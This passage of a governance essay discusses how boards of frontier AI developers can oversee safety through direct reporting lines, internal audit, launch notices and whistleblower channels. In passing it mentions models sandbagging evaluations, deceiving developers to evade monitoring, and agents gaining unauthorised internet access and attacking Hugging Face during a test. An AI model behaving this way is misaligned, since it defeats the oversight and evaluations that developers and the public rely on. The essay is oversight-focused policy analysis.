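| Who appoints her? | The chief executive, who then tells the committee | The committee, or the chief executive with its approval |
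| Who sets her pay? | The chief executive, including her bonus and shares | The committee |
| Who assesses her work? | The chief executive | The committee, after hearing from the chief executive |
| Who can dismiss her? | The chief executive | The committee, or the chief executive with its consent |
| Who sets the agenda? | Executives decide when she appears and edit her slides | She can add items and send papers unedited |
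| Does she meet directors in executive session? | No, an executive is always in the room | Yes, on a fixed schedule |

The dotted line in this example fails every test, yet the company could still announce that its head of safety reports to the board.

The power to dismiss the head of safety probably matters most, because a chief executive who has it can put pressure on everything else she does. But protection from dismissal isn't enough. Cynthia Cooper had some at WorldCom and still answered to the finance chief for most purposes. A chief executive could also leave the head of safety in her job but move her researchers to another department, or give their computing time to a product team. The committee should therefore approve her budget, including computing power, and hear in advance about any reorganisation of her team.

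The head of safety's executive sessions with the board need a fixed schedule. If she had to request one, the request would alert the chief executive that something was wrong, so she might put off asking until she was certain. Her shares in the company are a harder problem. If she holds a lot of them, she could lose money by recommending a delay, even when directors set her salary.

A direct line to the board could also shut the head of safety out of the decisions she is supposed to influence. If product managers see her as the board's informant, they may stop inviting her to early meetings, and she would hear about a launch only after they had made the main choices. Schuett already saw a divide between product and safety teams at some developers. OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives this objection some support. News of its agents' unauthorised internet access failed to pass from one team to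 another, and a head of safety whom engineers avoided would have learned even less.

Giving the head of safety two reporting lines, like the internal auditor's, would reduce this problem. The board committee would control her appointment, pay and dismissal, but she would still attend the chief executive's meetings and help plan launches. Only the head of safety needs this arrangement. If her whole team reported to a committee of part-time directors, nobody would manage its daily work.

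### The three lines model

The Institute of Internal Auditors publishes a framework for dividing up responsibility for risk, called the three lines model. Schuett reports that most listed companies use it, especially in finance. Each "line" is a group of staff with a different job:

1. Operating teams provide the product and have ultimate responsibility for managing its risks. At an AI developer, these are the research and product teams.
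2. Risk and safety functions give the operating teams expert help, but also monitor and challenge them. The head of safety belongs here, along with the staff who set danger thresholds and write safety assessments.
3. Internal audit stays out of daily operations and checks the other two groups' work for the board.

Outside auditors and regulators provide further checks.

An evaluation team could belong to either of the first two groups, depending on whose work it tests. Engineers who test their own model at checkpoints during training are part of an operating team. A separate team that tests the model again before release belongs with the safety functions, as long as its manager isn't also responsible for releasing it on time. Schuett notes that such a team might use prompts the model's developers haven't seen.

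Schuett reviewed public information about frontier developers, and none seemed to have adopted this model or to have a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit function. OpenAI and Anthropic have since set up board safety committees, and the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 includes an internal team to check safety controls.

### Safety teams that judge their own safeguards

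Suppose a safety team trains a filter to block requests for help with biological weapons, then advises the chief executive on whether the filter is good enough to release the model. The team is doing both an operating team's job and a safety function's job. A direct line to the board would protect the head of the team from commercial pressure, but she would still be assessing her own team's work and might overrate it in good faith.

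Splitting the team in two has drawbacks. The people who built the filter probably know its weak points best, and few others have the skills to test it. A developer could instead keep a single department but have different people test the filter, under a manager who had no part in building it. Anthropic has a somewhat similar team, whose explicit mandate, according to Schuett, is to show how the company's methods for controlling its models could fail. The manager of any such team should also meet the board committee, because directors need to hear when the builders and testers disagree.

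Engineers who move into internal audit can face the same conflict. Gomez and colleagues warn that auditors who come from technical or safety teams may lose their independence if they review controls they recently helped design. A cooling-off period would help, but the safeguards might change so much in a year that the engineer's expertise would be out of date.

The people who build a safeguard can also test it thoroughly and still miss that it isn't running everywhere it should. For example, Anthropic's biological weapons filters weren't running on contractors' chats, and better tests of the filters would not have revealed this. An internal auditor might have found the gap by comparing the company's list of protections with what was running on each system.

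### Schuett's argument for internal audit

Schuett thinks internal auditors could find weaknesses in how a developer manages risk, give directors more accurate information, and offer whistleblowers a trusted contact inside the company.

He gives the most detail on capability evaluations. A developer may never have tested for a particular danger, so auditors would examine how it chooses its tests and what other developers test for. They could use early evaluation results to predict later ones, which would help show how far to trust laboratory tests. They could also sit in on discussions of worrying results and challenge convenient interpretations. Auditors with enough technical skill might test for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly in evaluations.

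Auditors would also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. When Schuett wrote, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included commitments to pause if safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. He argues that a pause would be so costly that the people involved have strong reasons to judge the safeguards adequate. Auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read internal documents to find out whether this was happening.

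He says it is hard to tell what internal audit would have changed in the best-known case, the dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023. It could plausibly have helped with one of the earlier disputes, because an auditor could have checked, without waiting for a director to ask, which additions to GPT-4 the Deployment Safety Board had approved. It could not have repaired the directors' broader loss of trust in Altman.

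Schuett also acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, because auditors take up executives' and researchers' time and can delay decisions. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors could have found flaws that would have added weeks or months. He replies that delay can be in a company's own interest, since Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The comparison is weak because investors saw Bard's mistakes immediately, while a flawed test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons might never affect the share price.

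The benefits also depend on finding good auditors, and few people know both AI and auditing. Schuett suggests that developers train some professional auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing.

Schuett also worries that executives may capture internal auditors. An auditor may formally answer to the board, but she works beside the executives, needs their cooperation and may later want a job from one of them. Schuett accepts that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, so he wants outside auditors and independent red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses, to check the company as well.

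Directors can look for signs of capture by asking which topics the auditor dropped from her plan, who asked her to drop them, and how many of her findings changed after executives saw a draft. The risk of capture is a good reason not to rely on internal audit alone, but a board without internal audit would depend even more on what executives chose to report.

### What experts thought in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey by Schuett and colleagues, asked experts to rate proposed practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Internal audit averaged 1.29 across 51 answers. A board risk committee averaged 1.39 and a chief risk officer 1.38, but fewer people rated those two, and the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Assessing a model's risks before release scored clearly higher, at 1.90.

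The survey shows that internal audit was popular with respondents, but it can't show whether internal audit works. Some of the answers may also be out of date. Respondents gave an average of only 0.97 to treating internal use of models like an external release, but that was three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

### Designing an internal audit function

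Schuett left open how a developer should set up internal audit. Gomez and colleagues compare the options for what auditors examine, who employs them, how often they report and what they can see. They did not test the options at an AI company, so their ratings of costs and benefits are judgements based on auditing standards and published research.

They distinguish three possible subjects for an audit:

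| Subject | What auditors examine | Main advantage | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Dangerous capabilities, the quality of tests, and filters | The most direct evidence of danger | High cost and disruption to releases, and findings soon go out of date |
| Systems | Access controls, monitoring, security and incident response | Shows whether controls work in live operation | Can't show how dangerous the model is |
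| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions and escalation | Cheap, with longer-lasting findings | Can miss technical failures behind sound procedures |

Auditing governance alone can miss technical failures. Gomez and colleagues point out that Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had risk registers and written incident policies before its 2017 data breach, but had failed to patch the known vulnerabilities that hackers exploited. They conclude that audits of systems and governance give broader and longer-lasting coverage than audits of models. The missing monitors in OpenAI's hacking evaluations were a systems problem, so systems seem a sensible place for a developer's first audit.

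An AI developer can staff internal audit by hiring its own auditors, buying the whole service from an outside firm, or employing a head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent. But it knows the company less well, needs sensitive material to be shared outside the company, and may have a conflict of interest if it also sells consulting. Gomez and colleagues think the mixed arrangement is the best balance, although it takes more coordination. The company could show outside specialists only the less sensitive material and reserve the rest for its own auditors, or even for the head of audit alone. A company can also change its arrangement over time. Monzo, a British bank, used only outside auditors in 2018 and had a largely in-house team by 2024.

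Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, but at the recent pace of major releases, a developer could release three models between audits. Quarterly audits would be more current but would take a lot of time from the engineers and safety staff under review, so Gomez and colleagues would reserve them for the highest-risk areas and the aftermath of serious incidents. Auditors can also rapidly review an unexpected problem in six to eight weeks, though that is still up to about half the time between releases. Automated checks could run continuously, but someone would have to audit the software that performs them.

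Policies and organisation charts show what a company intends to do, and procedures and system documents show how it has designed its controls. To find out whether the controls work, auditors also need interviews, incident records, logs and test results. Without these, they can confirm that a policy exists but can't tell whether anyone follows it. Gomez and colleagues say that auditors without enough technical access should offer only "limited" assurance, a weaker conclusion than "reasonable" assurance, and should explain why. Directors should look for this wording, because limited assurance about a safeguard could mean that the auditors have only read about it.

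A company can give useful access without giving full access. For example, OpenAI let Apollo Research inspect the internal reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini, for a limited time and at a limited rate.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act regulates the most advanced general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice sets out one way for their developers to comply. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. Its Commitment 8 resembles the three lines model with the board on top. A developer presumptively fulfils the commitment's rules on responsibilities if it assigns them like this:

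- **Oversight:** a board committee or another suitable independent body oversees how the company manages large-scale risks from its models.
- **Ownership:** executives who run activities such as research and product development manage the risks those activities create.
- **Support and monitoring:** at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors and supports this work. This person must not also be responsible for research, products or other core business that may create the risks.
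- **Assurance:** someone such as a head of internal audit tells the board, or another suitable independent body, whether the company's risk management is adequate.

The basic commitment is less strict than this list. It requires assurance to the board or a similar body but includes internal audit only "if available", so a developer without internal auditors could try to comply in another way.

Commitment 8 guarantees few of the features that make a reporting line direct. It doesn't specify who appoints, pays or dismisses the risk officer or the auditor, or require private meetings with directors. It does require the company's management bodies to oversee whether people with these responsibilities have suitable staff, money, information and computing power. Independence for risk staff and protection from retaliation appear only as examples of a healthy risk culture.

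The risk officer can't also run activities that may create large-scale risks. This restriction may not resolve the conflict of interest in a safety team that judges its own safeguards, because a company could argue that building safeguards reduces risk and so isn't covered.

The code is also stricter about informing regulators than about informing directors. Developers that sign it promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning that their model was involved. Commitment 8 sets no deadline for telling the board, so the regulator could learn of a breach before the directors do.

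Signing the code is voluntary. A developer that refuses can choose a different structure but must still obey the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, developers can use the code to demonstrate compliance until European standards take effect. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the safety chapter far more demanding than industry practice but says its effect depends on wide adoption. Gomez and colleagues report that many frontier developers have committed to the code.

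### Illinois's outside audits

In 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, SB 315, requires the audits of developers with annual revenue above $500 million, starting in January 2028 at the earliest. Each year the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own safety framework.

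The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not require anyone to give the audit report to the board. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no House amendments to this text before the bill passed. The developer must also send the agency regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, but the Act does not require it to give directors a copy.

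Under the law's whistleblowing rules, the company must share employees' internal safety disclosures, and its responses to them, with officers and directors at least once a quarter. It doesn't have to share a disclosure with an officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

Directors could still learn something about reporting lines from the audit, because the auditor must assess the "empowerment" of the senior staff responsible for carrying out the law's requirements. A careful auditor might ask whether the chief executive, acting alone, can dismiss the head of safety. But the law doesn't define empowerment. It also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", although Schuett found no established methods for auditing frontier AI.

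Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the law lets management choose the auditor and replace one whose report it disliked.

A director of a Delaware company could use her inspection right to demand the full report, which the developer must keep for as long as it deploys a model and for five years afterwards. The board could more simply require its safety committee to hire the auditor and receive the unredacted report directly.

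## Notice to the board before a model is launched

A head of safety who can report directly to the board still has to decide which launches to mention, and might not have mentioned the launch of ChatGPT. A duty of prior notice removes that decision by requiring someone to tell directors before every launch of a defined kind. Most obvious definitions would miss at least one kind of launch that directors have good reason to hear about.

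### The five parts of a notice duty

A board that wants prior notice has to settle five things:

1. The trigger, meaning the event that makes notice necessary.
2. Who must give it.
3. How long before the event directors must receive it.
4. What it has to contain.
5. What happens if the company launches without it.

Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic fully tested any model that was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decided to deploy the model, they had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust "before moving forward". They also had to send the test report and any internal and external feedback on it.

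This clause clearly states who gives notice and what the notice contains, but it sets no minimum time before launch and no consequence for a missed notice.

Who sends the notice matters because nobody in the company knows everything about a launch. The chief executive knows the date but has a reason to present the model favourably. The head of safety knows the test results but may not know that the sales team has promised a customer early access. One solution is for the executive responsible for the launch to send the notice and for the head of safety to attach an assessment that the executive can't edit.

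Choosing a consequence for missed notice is harder. If a company had to withdraw a model whenever someone forgot to email the board, customers would suffer for a clerical mistake, and directors would hesitate to enforce the rule. A milder rule could delay the launch until the notice period ends. If the model has already launched, the executive would owe the safety committee a written explanation, and the committee could consider repeated failures when the board sets the executive's bonus.

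### Notice, approval and veto

If directors receive notice of a launch and don't reply, their rights determine whether it goes ahead. If they have only a right to notice, the launch goes ahead. It also goes ahead if they have a veto, because a veto has no effect until they use it. If the launch needs their approval, it has to wait.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy combines notice with approval. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report, then "promptly" share it with the board and the trust, along with their decisions and the internal feedback. Directors therefore usually learn of the decision after it is made. However, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves when a "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger because other companies'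 models already pose similar risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the approval requirement as an extra commitment for special cases.

### Four triggers and four hard cases

Four events could trigger notice to the board: a new model, new users, a new capability, or training that reaches a compute threshold, which is a set amount of computing power. The table shows whether each trigger would give directors notice in four awkward cases.

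| Case | A new model | New users | A new capability | A compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat interface on an existing model | No | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Limited trial run by a commercial partner | Only if a trial counts as a launch | Yes, if the partner's customers count | Only if tests have already found one | Yes, but at training, not at the trial |
| Internal use of an unreleased model | Only if internal use counts | Only if employees count | Only if tests have already found one | Yes, but at training, not at first use |
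| Small upgrade that crosses a danger threshold | Probably not | No | Yes, if someone tests for it | Probably not |

ChatGPT gave the general public access to an existing model through a chat interface. California's law requires a public report when a developer deploys a "new or substantially modified" frontier model, according to the National Law Review. Anthropic has proposed similar rules that would also apply when a company adds "a substantial and new capability" to an existing model. A new chat interface for an existing model could easily fall outside both rules.

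A "new users" trigger covers this case, but it should apply only to new groups of people, such as the general public, a partner's customers or the company's own staff. If it applied to every additional user, the company would have to notify directors whenever it opened in another country.

A rule that requires notice to the board only before a full release would leave out limited trials, which are a normal part of a careful release. Partnership on AI (2024) recommends that developers try frontier models in "limited, experimental environments" before considering full deployment. When OpenAI's partner Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 in India, the test reached only some Bing users, so an executive could have said in good faith that nobody had launched the model.

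A notice rule at OpenAI binds OpenAI's staff but not Microsoft's, so OpenAI can't warn its directors about a trial that Microsoft hasn't mentioned. The contract between a developer and its partner should therefore require the partner to tell the developer before starting a trial. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer already reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the company's policy, and could also check for such a clause.

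In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separated research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different protections at each stage. A board could ask for notice before a model moves from research to internal deployment. It would need to define "deployment", because companies are still working out what the term covers. *How GCs Can Get Ahead of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, from Today's General Counsel, advises lawyers to identify every use that might count as deployment under California's law.

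Under existing rules, reports on a model's internal use mostly come after that use has begun. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. These are risks from automated research and from high-stakes misalignment, in which a model with extensive access works against its developer. For its regular Risk Reports, Anthropic treats any model it deploys internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research as posing significantly greater risks. A board could use the same definition and ask to be notified before such research starts.

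Even a requirement to notify the board before internal deployment might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which happened during an evaluation. Evaluations often come before internal deployment, so directors who want to know about them could ask for notice before the first test in which a new model has hacking tools and any possible route to the internet.

Only a capability trigger is likely to cover a small upgrade that crosses a danger threshold, and it works only if someone runs the tests. Anthropic's May 2025 policy required a full assessment once a model reached four times the "effective compute" of the last fully assessed model, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. The policy also required one after six months of fine-tuning and other improvements.

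Suppose each upgrade multiplies effective compute by 1.9. Each is well short of a fourfold increase over the previous release. But the second upgrade has 1.9², or about 3.6 times, the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, and the third has 1.9³, or about 6.9 times. Anthropic measured from the last fully assessed model, so the third upgrade would have required a full assessment. If the first upgrade had crossed a danger threshold, however, the policy would not have required further testing at that point unless the Responsible Scaling Officer asked for it.

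One remedy is to run a less extensive test on every upgrade. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes "lighter-touch" evaluations that the company may run when it releases an updated model. The framework also contains an exemption that boards should not copy. OpenAI reviews every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating, but considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. If releases are weeks apart, that exemption could apply at almost every review.

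A fixed compute threshold helps even less with upgrades. METR explains that the EU AI Act's safety requirements generally apply to companies that have used at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of training) to train a model deployed in the EU. For a developer whose new models all exceed this threshold, it works much like a "new model" trigger. Its main advantage is that the company can estimate how much compute a model will use before training begins, when no test results exist.

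A combined trigger of new users or a new dangerous capability covers all four cases, provided that employees and partners' customers count as users and that someone tests each upgrade. It could read like this:

The executive responsible must notify the safety committee before a model reaches a new group of users, including employees and a partner's customers. The executive must also notify the committee before the company releases any version that has crossed a danger threshold or that the company cannot show to be below one.

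The last few words matter because tests are often inconclusive. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed it.

### A year of launches

David Robinson, who recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, said that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. Gomez and colleagues' estimate of 110 days applies only to major releases, and other launches can come sooner. For example, OpenAI's *Safety* page lists the launch of GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026, nine weeks after the company began rolling out GPT-6 Astra.

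A hypothetical developer makes 13 releases a year, one every 28 days. Four are new models and nine are upgrades. The developer finishes its evaluations five days before each planned launch.

| | 14-day notice | 72-hour notice | Monthly pipeline report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What directors know about the evaluations | Partial results, with nine days of testing left | Final results, two days old | Whatever tests have finished by then |
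| Time for questions | Two weeks | Three days | Often several weeks, but mostly about plans |
| Effect on the launch | Nine days' delay if the notice must include final results | None | None |

If the 14-day notice has to contain final results, each launch slips by nine days. A developer that can work on the next release in the meantime can release as often as before. One that can't will need 37 days per cycle instead of 28, which cuts its releases from 13 a year to about ten. It might instead keep its launch date by ending the tests nine days early, which would give directors two weeks to study weaker evidence.

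The 72-hour notice fits this schedule, but a company could send it on Friday evening for a launch on Monday evening. Requiring three working days' notice would prevent this. With a weekend in between, that is five calendar days, so the company could still just about meet the requirement by sending the notice when the tests finish.

A pipeline report is a regularly updated list of the models a company is training, testing and preparing to release. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests what developers could share before a large training run, either publicly or with trusted partners. Its list includes:

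- when training should begin and end, and how much computing power it will use
- a description of the training data, such as how much of it is biological sequences
- the model's expected capability, and whether it will approach a risk threshold
- how the company will monitor progress and risks during training.

The same list would work for directors if it also gave the planned dates for internal use, partner trials and public launch. Directors could then set aside time for a worrying model weeks ahead. The list can't include results from tests nobody has run yet, so it works best with a 72-hour notice that gives directors those results.

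Under the combined trigger, each of the four new models requires one notice before employees use it and another before its public launch, for a total of eight. If the company also runs three partner trials, launches two new products on existing models, and makes nine upgrades, two of which may cross a danger threshold, the total rises to 15 notices. Twelve pipeline reports bring the number of documents to 27 a year, or about one a fortnight. The other seven upgrades appear only in the pipeline reports. Requiring separate notices for them would raise the number of notices to 22, while a rule that covered only public launches of new models would produce four.

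GPT-6 Astra shows why a notice rule should cover suspected capabilities. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI began rolling it out two days later, before a 72-hour notice period starting with the announcement would have ended. But the company had said in early August that Astra might reach that level, and a notice then would have given directors nearly four weeks. The directors may well have known before either announcement.

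### Who has proposed prior notice

Anthropic's May 2025 clause is the clearest published example of a duty to notify directors before deployment. The July 2026 policy is weaker on this point because it requires Anthropic to inform the board after a Risk Report is approved, and these reports come out every three to six months rather than with each new model. Directors might therefore receive two to four notices a year, with several releases in between. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the policy doesn't require it to send this to the board first. The company may still tell its directors voluntarily.

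The trustees have a stronger promise of regular information than the directors do. In April 2026 Anthropic made regular briefings of the Long-Term Benefit Trust a formal requirement. Under the policy, these briefings will cover model training, capability evaluations and safeguards, which makes them fairly close to a pipeline report.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework requires the company to present material changes to the framework to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, but has no similar rule for launches. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can reject its safety advisers' recommendations, subject to the committee's oversight. The Decoder also describes briefings to the committee on major releases. These are the closest OpenAI comes to prior notice, but whether the committee is briefed depends on who decides which releases are major. Axios' *OpenAI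 to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the arrangement may change.

Many other developers may not have a suitable committee to notify. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed the published frameworks of 12 developers and found a board-level risk committee with an oversight role at only three. Nine scored 10% or less on that measure. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% because its board or risk management committee makes the final decisions. This right of approval means its directors would have to hear about those decisions in advance.

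Legislators have concentrated on informing the public and regulators. California's report is due "at or before" deployment, so a company could comply even if its directors first read the report on its website on launch day. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the White House accord and mentions no notice to directors before a launch.

Scholars have mostly proposed new bodies to oversee releases. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* considers, as one option, an ethics board that oversees model releases, with its duties written into its charter or the company's bylaws. Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* discusses a mandatory board committee on security and safety at AI start-ups. Either body would need a rule requiring notice before launch, because it can't review a release it doesn't know about.

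### Emergencies

Anthropic's May 2025 clause had no exception for emergencies, but a rule with a fixed number of hours needs one. A company that finds a dangerous flaw should be able to restrict or withdraw a model at once and tell directors afterwards. If it needs to release an upgrade quickly to block a jailbreak that people are already using, the executive could phone the committee's chair, release the upgrade, and send the full notice within 24 hours.

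A rival's launch the next morning should not count as an emergency, although that is probably when executives will most want to use the exception. The pipeline report should list every use of the exception, and five uses in a year would mean that the definition of an emergency is too loose.

### Is notice worth having?

An obvious objection to requiring notice is that it could delay launches. A 72-hour notice causes no delay in the hypothetical calendar, but a company in a hurry may finish its tests the night before launch and then have to wait three days. That delay seems reasonable, because directors have particular reason to ask about a launch that so closely follows the last test. A 14-day wait after final results is much harder to defend for every release, though it could make sense for a model that has crossed a new danger threshold.

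Routine notices are a more serious problem. After ten harmless ones, a busy director may not read the eleventh carefully, and an executive could hide a risky launch among minor ones without breaking any rule. It would help if each notice were limited to one page and its first lines stated what has changed since the last release and whether anyone on the safety team objects. The full board could receive only the notices that report an objection or a crossed threshold, while the safety committee receives all 15.

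Notice is useful even to directors who can't stop a launch, although critics can argue that it is pointless for them. Some directors can delay a release, including the members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Others can at least ask for a board meeting. Morgans Hotel Group called one on a Friday for the following day, so three days is enough time if a majority wants to meet. A director with no support can still ask in writing whether any tester disagreed with the decision to launch, which gives an executive who expects the question a reason to find out the answer before setting the date.

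A notice also leaves a dated record of what directors knew, which could help stockholders who accuse a Delaware board of ignoring a warning. Some directors may therefore prefer to hear less, and a company's lawyers may advise executives to keep the notices bland. Requiring every notice to cover the same items makes this harder, since the sender has to include the test results and any dissent or visibly leave them out.

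Finally, the committee could decide in advance that its own outside technical adviser will receive the full evaluation report whenever a notice reports dissent or a result above a threshold. The committee would need to hire the adviser beforehand, because three days is too short to find an expert, agree confidentiality terms and get a useful opinion on the tests.

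## Employees who take safety concerns to directors

A launch notice may report no dissent because everybody agreed, or because a manager left out an objection. The employee who objected can still go to a director herself. Unlike a head of safety with a direct line to the board, she has no regular meeting with directors, informing them isn't part of her role, and she may be fired for trying. But her complaint can reach the board even when everyone in the official chain has a reason to keep quiet.

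### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to set up an anonymous process for staff to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that one signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage. The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking. Whistleblower laws didn't help, because they protect people who report lawbreaking and the risks the signatories feared weren't yet illegal.

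If employees could reach the board only anonymously, directors would have to judge a technical claim from someone they might not be able to question. An independent organisation could check the claim, and a regulator could act if the directors ignored it.

OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors in March 2024 and published its policy on raising concerns that October. A hotline can hide the caller's name, but it does not ensure that directors hear about the reports unless someone is required to pass them on. Anthropic's quarterly updates to its board cover reports that the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy, but they may not include a researcher's concern that the policy itself is too weak, because that is not a report of a breach.

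### California's anonymous process

California turned part of the signatories' request into law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which contains the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to give certain employees "a reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. A large developer has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

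The process is only for employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and, in some circumstances, a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. A safety researcher would usually qualify, but a salesperson who overheard something alarming probably wouldn't. Most contractors wouldn't qualify either. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law.

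A covered employee can use the process if she believes in good faith that her information shows either a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the Act. A catastrophic risk means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. A violation, such as a breach of the developer's own safety framework, is often easier to show. For example, if the developer promised monitoring in its framework and the monitors are off, she can report that without having to show a catastrophic risk.

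The company must then update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. As in Illinois, it must also share the disclosures and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

This exception only removes the duty to send the quarterly material to the accused person. The law doesn't specify who runs the process, so a complaint about the general counsel could go to the general counsel. A board could prevent this by having an outside law firm receive the complaints and copy them to the chair of the safety committee.

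The ban on retaliation protects a covered employee who reports a concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. She must have "reasonable cause" for her belief, which is a higher standard than good faith. An employee who sincerely reports a weak suspicion through the anonymous process could therefore lack protection if the company worked out who she was.

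An employee who sues has to show only that her protected report contributed to how the developer treated her. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated her the same way anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can also grant a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider whether the developer's conduct would deter other employees from speaking up.

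Little is publicly known about how often employees have used the process since January 2026. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish yearly figures on employee reports, but only on those his office has reviewed, so complaints that stay inside a company won't appear. The Act sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for failures such as not following a safety framework, but it doesn't list failing to run the anonymous process among them.

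California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The complaint quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", so employees' public statements can become evidence against their employer. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that every major laboratory had identified the same problem and that the company had been open about it, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

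A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect former employees and independent contractors as well as current staff, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in September 2026, but it was still pending in November. Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill that would require developers to protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

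### From complaint to board minutes

In this hypothetical example, a developer promises in its published framework to repeat its biological weapons tests after every upgrade. A researcher learns that her team skipped the tests for the latest upgrade, which customers are already using. She reports this anonymously on 3 March, the day after a quarterly board meeting.

| Date | What happens | What can go wrong |
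|---|---|---|
| 3 March | She fills in an online form | **Identified:** only four people knew about the skipped tests |
| 6 March | A company lawyer labels the complaint "release scheduling" | **Filtered:** under that label, the company may decide that the law doesn't cover it |
| 12 March | An investigator questions the head of evaluations | **Identified:** he can guess who complained |
| 3 April | She gets her first monthly update, "under review" | **Lost:** if she has left the company, nobody can ask her follow-up questions |
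| 24 April | Testers run the missing tests, the model passes, and the investigator closes the case | **Filtered:** nobody checks whether the team skipped tests for earlier upgrades |
| 29 May | The lawyer writes a summary for the board: "One process concern, resolved" | **Filtered:** the summary doesn't mention biological weapons |
| 11 June | The minutes record that directors "noted the report on employee concerns" | **Lost:** no director knows enough to ask a question |

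The complaint takes 100 days to reach the board, and customers use an untested model for at least 52 of those days. The company could claim to have met the quarterly deadline. Giving the board a summary is harder to defend, because the law requires the company to share "the disclosures and responses", which suggests that directors should receive the complaint itself. If the directors had read the researcher's complaint, they would have learned that the company broke its framework.

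Sending the original complaint to the committee chair on the day it arrives would fix most of this. The company could remove details that identify the sender, as long as someone outside the accused team decides which ones. The minutes should record how many complaints arrived, how many remain open and what the directors asked. The researcher can also cite the clause of the framework that the team broke, which makes the label "release scheduling" hard to justify.

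### The dismissals at OpenAI

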